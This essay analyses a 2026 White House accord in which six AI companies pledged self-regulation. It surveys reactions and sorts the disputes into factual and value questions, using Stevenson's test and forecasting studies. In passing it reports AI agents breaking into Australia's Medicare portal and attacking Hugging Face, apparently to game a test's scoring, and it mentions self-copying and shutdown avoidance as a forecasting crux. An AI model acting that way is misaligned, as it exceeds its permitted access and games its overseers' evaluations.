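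The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. The Accord's only sentence on legislation says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This binds nobody, but Trump had promised earlier that day never to "stifle" the technology.

### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies. It does not name auditors or specify what they must test. It also sets no capability thresholds or conditions under which a company should hold back a model. All six companies already had their own frameworks, most of which go further on these points. A company could have all four layers in place and still release a dangerous model if its own rules allowed it.

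The companies also do not have to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, which does not have to tell anyone else. If the Accord had been in force when OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI could have fixed the fault and informed its auditor and board without ever telling Australia.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States points out that the signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only when promising to meet. By contrast, agreements with the committee, which can impose conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security, must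 by law be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

This is slightly unfair, since the text also says that the companies "are committed to doing this". But it does not say how much they have to do. A company could claim to have kept its word whether an auditor spent a year inside it with full access to its training records or a week reading documents the company had picked out.

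The Accord's call for an independent board committee is similarly weak because it does not define independence or give the committee power to stop a release. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can in effect choose the directors who would oversee him.

### From the signing to the first deadlines

At the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On 4 October he announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests.

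Members of the administration's task force met representatives of all six companies on 3 December and set the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them, citing a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
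| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates improve the Accord because outsiders can now ask a company simple questions, such as whether it has hired an auditor. Their order is less helpful, because an auditor who starts on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards, and the board committee may meet before the auditor has assessed anything. The first board review may therefore show only that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards. The White House calls the standards "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own.

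CNA's report mentions no consequence for missing a deadline and no plan to publish what the auditors find. The first real test of the Accord will come at the end of December.

### The president and the companies

Trump described the Accord as "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection". Asked whether it was binding, he said it was "morally binding". He thought companies understood that they had to police themselves, and he wanted nothing to endanger the American lead. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

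Zuckerberg was the most enthusiastic signatory. He told reporters the Accord was "a start", and later wrote that it was "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence that each company's technology would work as intended. The controls could well make the technology more reliable, but people outside the companies will not see the auditors' reports. For now they have to take the companies' word for it, and most Americans do not trust the companies much.

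Amodei was more guarded. Standing next to Trump, he said AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". He also said companies needed to work together so that "we can win safely". The accord gave him an auditor with unspecified access and a promise of meetings, much less than he had asked for two weeks earlier. Signing was consistent with his view that companies should begin while legislatures work, and he did not claim the accord was enough.

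AI Central writes that the Accord asks for less than any of the signatories had publicly demanded that month. This is true of Anthropic and OpenAI but much less true of Meta, since Zuckerberg had implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Musk commented on X with only the words "Super Intelligence" and a link. Altman left the signing to Brockman and said on television that day that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", sometimes by not training a model.

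### Accelerationists and free-market writers

David Sacks attended the White House lunch but does not seem to have published a verdict on the Accord. He had written about voluntary restraint in a 13 September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He argued that they already had selfish reasons to be careful, because they would face huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack and because customers disliked unpredictable models.

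The Accord partly fits this view, because it is voluntary and creates no regulator. But Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland, and in his September post he called METR "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff. He also accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel, so he would have reason to dislike regular meetings between them.

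Liability is a weaker check than Sacks suggests, because victims must know whom to sue, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. FTC chairman Ferguson suggested a partial remedy four days before the signing. He said the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches might also apply to AI developers (The Straits Times, *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*).

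In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation (Londono, 2026). But he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Londoño also argues that a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once a company makes it in public, because the FTC can punish companies that deceive consumers. This would need no new law, and it suits the present FTC fairly well. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that the agency still pursues false claims about AI products, although it has cut back on cases about what the products can do. But it would be hard to show that a company's controls were not "robust", and much easier to show that it had not hired an auditor by 31 December.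 A company might also avoid a deception case by openly withdrawing from the Accord. And the FTC chooses its cases under instructions from the White House not to burden AI innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this as one reason why, in December 2025, the agency set aside an order against Rytr, whose software could mass-produce fake customer reviews. Lima-Strong's *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (2026) reports that Ferguson told senators in April that the FTC must not become the "general all-purpose AI regulator". The FTC's power to punish deception therefore gives the Accord some legal force, but only if the administration wants to use it.

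AI Central sees the Accord as regulatory capture. It argues that the signatories already have all four layers, so a law based on them would cost these companies almost nothing, while smaller companies, developers of open models and independent researchers would have to build the layers from scratch. On this view, the companies really wanted the sentence about possible legislation.

The December deadlines for having an internal team and an outside auditor suggest that some signatories lacked one or both, which weakens the first step of this argument. The worry about rivals is more reasonable, because a small group that publishes an open model may not have a board, let alone an independent board committee. Legislators could exempt such groups, as California exempts smaller companies, but the Accord includes no such recommendation.

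### The Center for AI Safety's newsletter

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman signed, neither endorsed nor rejected the Accord in its newsletter. Its *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes the Accord as still effectively self-regulation and finds that its four layers go little further than earlier promises, such as promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators.

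The newsletter gave more weight to the promise to meet regularly. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. The newsletter suggested that the meetings could be the most important part of the Accord if it works as the antitrust waiver Amodei had asked for.

That condition is doubtful, because a president cannot suspend a statute by signing a one-page agreement. His signature may reassure the companies that the Justice Department won't sue them over meetings he endorsed, but private plaintiffs still can. The text also covers only standards and best practices. An agreement on how to test for hacking would fit that description much better than one to delay the next model.

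The newsletter also found the sentence about legislation somewhat encouraging, because Trump had recently called claims about AI risk a "hoax". In 2023, several supporters of Responsible Scaling Policies had the same hope for legislation, but they later lost it.

### Critics of self-regulation

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote on the day of the signing: "Self-regulation? That's a recipe for disaster." She did not explain further in that post. Representative Yvette Clarke, also a Democrat, objected to "another closed-door meeting" and to promises that companies make and break in secret. Her complaint is more specific, and publishing the auditors' findings would partly address it.

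Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a more precise criticism for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the Accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Accord's text supports him, since each company chooses its auditor and decides what the auditor may examine. The December meeting seems to have let each company write its own minimum standards as well.

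Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). According to Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*, she recalled that social media companies had also offered to police themselves about a decade earlier. She wants Congress to pass a law, as it did for railways, medicines and nuclear power. The comparison with social media is a fair warning about incentives, but a weaker argument against outside audits, which could work well if somebody other than the company set their terms.

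The reports by Eastland, NEPM and Common Dreams quote nobody from the AI Now Institute, but other critics made similar arguments. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told NEPM that reducing the harm to Americans would require legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Action, which campaigns against data centres, compared a self-regulating AI industry to an arsonist working as a firefighter. He wants to stop construction of the largest data centres.

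No auditor working under the Accord could satisfy Jones, because the dangers the Accord names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems in unintended ways. A company could pass every audit while its data centres raised local electricity bills. Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to schools near data centres or to reduce energy costs, but that was separate from the four layers.

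Pollsters do not seem to have asked the public about the Accord by name. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac poll from the time of the signing in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails.

### The verdicts side by side

Several people gave their verdict in a sentence or two, so the table's last column is partly inferred from what they have said elsewhere.

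| Who | Approve or reject | Claim of fact | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Approves | Companies understand that they must police themselves | American leadership and growth |
| Zuckerberg | Approves | Controls and several layers of review make it likelier that models work as intended | Public confidence in the technology |
| Amodei | Signed, with reservations | The risks are real, and how to address them is unsettled | Staying ahead safely |
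| Sacks | No verdict on the Accord; earlier supported voluntary slowing | Liability and customers already discipline the leading companies | Free competition |
| Londoño, Cato Institute | Approves, with open questions | The FTC can punish companies that break public promises | Limited government |
| AI Central | Rejects | Signatories already comply, and a later law would burden their rivals | Open competition |
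| Center for AI Safety | Neither | The layers add little, but the meetings may allow joint work on safety | Preventing catastrophe |
| Wheeler | Rejects as insufficient | Companies decide how much oversight they get | Public accountability |
| Warren | Rejects | Companies will not restrain themselves | Protecting the public |
| Khan | Rejects | Self-regulation failed with social media | Holding powerful companies to account |
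| Jones | Rejects | An industry driven by profit cannot regulate itself safely | Protecting communities from data centres |

The Center for AI Safety, AI Central and Wheeler all think the Accord demands little of the companies. The Center for AI Safety hopes it will lead to something stronger, while AI Central fears it will. Wheeler objects to the Accord because it is weak. Londoño could agree with much of their description and still approve, because he prefers self-regulation backed by existing law to new government rules.

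Sacks and Wheeler both have grounds to doubt the outside auditors. Sacks thinks the best-known evaluators are too close to Anthropic, and Wheeler's complaint implies that a company could limit what its auditor looks at. A public body that appointed the auditors and decided what they could examine would deal with both problems. Wheeler might welcome that, but Sacks would probably see it as a step towards the "DMV for AI" he warned about in August.

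## Which disagreements are about facts and which about values

A disagreement is about facts if it would end once both sides accepted the same facts, and about values if it would continue. If David Sacks and Tom Wheeler agreed on every fact about the White House Accord, including how independent its auditors were and how many faults they caught, Sacks would probably still want the government to stay out of it, and Wheeler would still want the public to have a say in what the auditors examine. If so, their disagreement is about values.

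Most arguments about voluntary safety frameworks involve both facts and values, and people often argue about the wrong one. For example, someone who objects to companies choosing their own thresholds may dispute the accuracy of a biological weapons test, even though a perfect test would not resolve that objection.

### Stevenson's test

The philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their wishes cannot both be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his example of a mother who doesn't want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway, so injury statistics cannot end the argument.

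Most disputes are less clear than John's. When a union asks for higher wages and the company refuses, they want different things, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. Stevenson's test is to imagine that they settle all these factual questions. If they still want different things, the dispute is still open. It ends when they want the same thing, even if they never agree about the cost of living.

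Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments relies on that last possibility, since people with very different forecasts can want the same promise.

What people want also determines which facts they need to argue about, as Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary* notes in its account of Stevenson's essay. Whether a jailbreak takes ten hours or forty matters a lot to Habryka but very little to someone campaigning against facial recognition.

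Stevenson also believed that moral judgements consist at least partly of attitudes. People can use his test without accepting this, and they can go on reasoning after discovering that they disagree about values. Müller and Spielkamp, for example, argue that no number of future people can outweigh a living person's basic rights, and a reader could change her mind because of that argument without learning any new fact. VirtualSalt's *A Summary Critique of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2021) quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who thought people often call something a value judgement because that is easier than examining their own convictions.

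### The Denver bullets

In 1974, the Denver, Colorado, police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones. The police chief said the old bullets did not reliably stop a person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups were among those who opposed the change. Opponents said the new bullets were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. The Denver Public Library holds a proposed ban, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974). Each side found ballistics experts to support it.

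The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman thought the two sides in a dispute over bullets were confusing what a bullet should do with what each bullet does. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how this confusion had led policy makers to judge ballistics without being qualified to, while ballistics experts made policy, which they did poorly.

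Hammond and Adelman split the work between policy makers and ballistics experts. The policy makers identified what mattered in a bullet: how well it stopped someone, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. The experts then rated each bullet on those three points, without having to say which one the police should buy. Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings, weighting each point equally, and recommended a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously or harm bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it.

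Equal weights were a convenient choice, but any weights would have favoured the recommended bullet over the old one, since it was better on all three points. It could be better on all three because stopping power depended mainly on the width of the wound, while the danger to bystanders depended on how far the bullet penetrated.

Few AI policy options are better than the alternatives in every respect. A cheap audit that finds real faults might be one, but a strict capability threshold holds back useful models along with dangerous ones, so people have to decide how much each effect matters.

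Separating the jobs can also fail in practice. *Citizen Participation and Judgment in Policy Analysis* (Stewart, Dennis and Ely, 1984) studied a citizens' task force on urban air quality and found that the planners' judgements, not the citizens', seemed to determine the outcome. A public body that set the acceptable level of AI risk could have the same problem if it relied on developers' staff to explain its options.

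### A small model with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how people who agree about most things can still reach opposite verdicts on a framework:

net value = k × r − d × R

Here k is the chance that the company keeps its framework, and r is the risk the framework removes if the company does. The chance that the framework delays a law is d, and R is the risk the law would have removed. Both r and R are in points of catastrophic risk. The numbers below are all invented.

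If k is 0.5, r is 4 and R is 10, the framework removes 2 points of risk on average. A 0.1 chance of delaying the law adds back 1 point on average, so the framework reduces risk by 1 point overall. A 0.3 chance adds back 3 points, so the framework increases risk by 1 point overall. It reduces risk overall only if the chance of delay is below 0.2.

| Chance of delaying a law (d) | Risk removed by the framework (k × r) | Risk left by the delay (d × R) | Net value |
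|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

This disagreement is factual, as was much of the 2023 quarrel between safety researchers. Campos and Christiano both wanted less catastrophic risk, but Campos feared that company policies would lead to weak law, while Christiano expected them to make effective law more likely. The value of d must be negative to represent Christiano's view. If a framework raised the chance of a law by 0.1, the framework would be worth +3.

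Settling one fact may not change anyone's verdict. Suppose a critic thinks the chance of delay is 0.5. Even if the company were certain to keep every promise, the framework would remove 4 points of harm and cause 5, so she would still judge against it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, illustrates this with an imaginary forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 per cent and would keep it there whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured at least 100 people before 2030.

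A stricter promise can be worth less under this formula. If a promise to pause would remove 8 points of risk but the company has only a 0.1 chance of keeping it, the promise is worth 0.8. A promise to publish risk reports that would remove 2 points and has a 0.9 chance of being kept is worth 1.8. Williams and Freund reasoned in roughly this way when they came to prefer Anthropic's new policy. If the chance of a pause had been 0.5, the old promise would have been worth 4, and they should have preferred the old policy.

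AI ethics critics would subtract something else:

net value = k × r − d × R − w × h

The new term h is present-day harm that goes unaddressed because people are attending to the framework, and w is the weight someone gives that harm relative to catastrophic risk. If h is 2 and the chance of delay stays at 0.1, someone who gives present-day harm a weight of 0.4 subtracts 0.8 and values the framework at +0.2, while someone who gives it 0.6 subtracts 1.2 and values the framework at −0.2. They agree about every effect the framework has, so further measurement will not settle their disagreement.

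The size of h is still a factual question. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines suggest that attention to catastrophe does not reduce public concern about other problems. If it takes nothing else away from those problems either, h is zero and the weight makes no difference.

Accelerationists would also need to count the benefits lost when a framework delays a model. Adding up such different things is contentious. The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments* introduces two opposed essays on cost-benefit analysis. Brian Mannix of George Washington University considers it a largely objective way to identify the public's values, while Adam Finkel of the University of Pennsylvania argues that it contains hidden value judgments of its own.

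People also care about more than the amount of risk. Research described in *Science, Values, & Risk* found that the public reacts to uncertainty and unfairness, which technical assessments capture badly. A risk that a company imposes on strangers may seem worse than an equal risk to its own shareholders.

### Sorting the disputes

| Dispute | Kind | What evidence could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies keep their promises? | Factual, testable now | Outside evaluators could compare a company's conduct with its framework |
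| Do frameworks delay law? | Factual, partly testable now | Researchers could study lobbying records and compare bills that had company policies to copy with bills that did not |
| What do frameworks cost small firms? | Factual, testable now | Firms of different sizes could report what they spend on staff, tests and delays |
| How likely is catastrophe? | Factual, hard to test soon | Dangerous behaviour in tests could shift some people's estimates |
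| Who should decide how much risk is acceptable? | Value | Evidence could show who understands the risks, but not who has the right to impose them |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Value | Evidence could show how often tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm |
| How much do future people count against present ones? | Value | Better estimates could show whether the answer changes the policy |

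Researchers could make progress fairly quickly on the cost to small firms, mostly by collecting accounts. The effect on legislation is harder to study because nobody can observe how California's politics would have gone without Anthropic's framework. But researchers could check legislators' records to see whether they cited company promises as a reason to act or to wait.

Whether companies keep their promises is only partly a question of fact. Habryka and Hubinger both know what Anthropic changed in its policy, but they disagree about how far a company may rewrite a promise that others have relied on, and better records would not settle that disagreement.

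The burden of proof matters most when test results are ambiguous. Dhami and Mumpower describe Hammond's argument that people deciding under uncertainty can make two kinds of mistake, and that such mistakes favour one group over another. A developer can release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Delaying it would be a mistake nine times out of ten, so releasing it is worse on average only if a wrong release is more than nine times as bad as a wrong delay. Someone who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad will want proof of safety, while someone who considers it five times as bad will want proof of danger. They might agree on how many people each mistake would hurt and still weigh those people's losses differently.

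We can apply Stevenson's test to the question of who should decide by supposing that Anthropic and a public regulator would set the same thresholds. Someone who objects only because companies choose badly would then have no complaint. Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, would probably still have one, because he objects to treating AI's developers as the only people able to regulate it. Many people hold both objections, and company leaders can answer the one about competence without addressing the other.

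The weight given to future people sometimes makes no practical difference. Leahy and Alfour believe the chance of extinction is at least 10 per cent. If they are right, the eight billion people now alive are reason enough for severe restrictions. If the chance is one in a million, the case for such restrictions depends almost entirely on people who do not yet exist.

### An experiment in disagreeing

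In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people differ so much about the chance of catastrophe. Its forecasting tournament the year before had found large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters, according to the institute's full report. The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their dispute.

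The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes two groups of 11 people, one sceptical about AI risk and the other concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

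| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| The same, at the end | 0.12 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields | 90 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Chance of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
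| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups' views hardly converged, and many participants did not attribute changes in their views to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century, but differed over how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

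The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Answering one of the best would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points). Another strong crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of danger would change their views.

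METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. A sceptic could therefore treat the attack as a failed security test rather than a bid for power.

This is a factual disagreement by Stevenson's test, because both groups were estimating the same probability. It persisted partly because the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. No single event before 2030 is likely to overturn either starting assumption.

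*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025, *Risk Analysis*) describes a small study of people the institute chose because they disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show how easily ordinary readers change their minds. The study also took place before Anthropic published its first framework.

People with such different estimates might still agree about a particular framework. If it removed a twentieth of the risk, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the framework would save 80 million lives on average by the concerned group's final estimate and 480,000 by the sceptics'. Under the invented figures used earlier for the accelerationists' argument, a two-week delay would lead to 38,000 deaths and a six-month delay to 500,000. Even the sceptics' figure is far above the first number, though slightly below the second. Both groups could therefore accept a framework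 that required tests and short holds, but only the concerned group would have reason to accept a long pause.

### Common ground without the same forecast

In November 2025, two groups of writers with very different forecasts about AI published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement that lists eleven points of agreement. One group had written "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The other, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had written "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI's effects will spread gradually, as electricity's did.

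In Asterisk, three writers of "AI 2027" gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet all of them wanted the law or some other authority to require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and they wanted independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training. They also agreed that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems.

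This is Stevenson's second way for a dispute to end. The writers still disagree about the future, but they want the same thing on disclosure and audits, which is more than any voluntary framework guarantees. The statement came out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

Kapoor and Narayanan still disagree with the "AI 2027" writers about control. Kapoor and Narayanan think controls can manage much of the danger from AI even if nobody solves alignment, while the "AI 2027" writers expect those controls to fail once AI greatly exceeds human abilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the idea that policy makers can give some risks low priority as "speculative". This disagreement is close to the dispute over the burden of proof, and might continue even if both sides shared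 a forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

People can also agree on a factual claim and be wrong. All the signatories expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Whether that counts depends on what "independently" means and whether mathematics is a science, but the prediction now looks less likely to hold.

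Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) seek broader agreement in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that the world needs arrangements that let people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build those arrangements. Sacks and Wheeler could probably both accept that, so it would not help them decide who should appoint an auditor.

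### Can anyone separate the two?

Some philosophers object that values enter long before anyone weighs the results. Douglas notes that scientists widely accept that they need values to choose projects and set limits on their methods. Before OpenAI tested anything, for example, its framework defined severe harm in a way that excluded wrongful rejections by hiring tools, and measuring those rejections carefully later would not change that. Even r, presented as a fact in the model above, covers only the risks that somebody thought worth including.

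Douglas and other critics of "value-free" science think research itself also requires value judgments. For instance, a tester has to choose the score at which a model counts as dangerous, and lowering it catches more dangers but causes more false alarms. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) concludes that analyses used to make policy should reflect the public's values and be open to influence by citizens.

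This is a good reason not to let a company's testers choose the harms and pass marks alone, but a weaker reason to give up on separating facts from values. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) argue in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* that the separation need not be complete. Values that both sides share can stay mixed in with the facts without causing trouble. Almost everyone wants to prevent a biological attack, so a test for weapons knowledge can take that for granted. But people disagree about whether discrimination belongs in a safety framework, so a company should openly state and defend its choice.

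The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson draws a related distinction between neutrality and impartiality. Someone can deny that science is neutral between moral views and still want it to be impartial, meaning that researchers accept a theory only because of the evidence and its scientific merits. For example, AlgorithmWatch may investigate welfare software because it cares about the people who depend on benefits, but it still needs data to determine whether the software wrongly rejects more of them.

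People's values can also affect which evidence they believe. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, reviews research on this bias and points out that some of it is legitimate, since someone with good grounds for a belief may reasonably demand more from a study that contradicts it. Values also don't explain everything. *Fact-free gun policy?* replies to researchers who thought culture largely decided which evidence people accepted about guns. Those researchers' measures of culture and social background together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gun control. The remaining 92 per cent is not all due to evidence, but some of it could be.

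Mazur tested whether a referee could separate factual disagreements from value disagreements in a real dispute, over high-voltage power lines in the 1970s. Marino and Becker, his later co-authors, were the lines' main scientific critics. They first claimed in a list that the lines' electric fields "can cause biological effects", which nobody could disprove because there is always another effect to look for. After most of the four opposing experts criticised the list through Mazur, Marino and Becker claimed instead that people exposed for as little as five years would differ from others in growth, stress and other measurable ways. The exchange also showed that one opposing expert had never held a view they attributed to him.

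Claims about frameworks also need to be specific enough to test. "Companies can't be trusted" is as hard to test as "can cause biological effects". An easier claim to test is "At least two of the six signatories will not have hired an outside auditor by 31 December 2026", and the result would not show whether voluntary agreements are a good idea.

When Mazur then proposed a debate on the facts, the experts who considered the lines safe refused. Some thought a public hearing would give the critics undeserved credibility. Mazur concluded that such disputes are often mainly about political goals, and that settling the facts may not change the minds of people already involved. He still thought the facts were worth settling for people who had not yet taken a side. Many people are in that position on AI, since about a third of Americans told Verasight they were unsure who should have the final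 say over safety.
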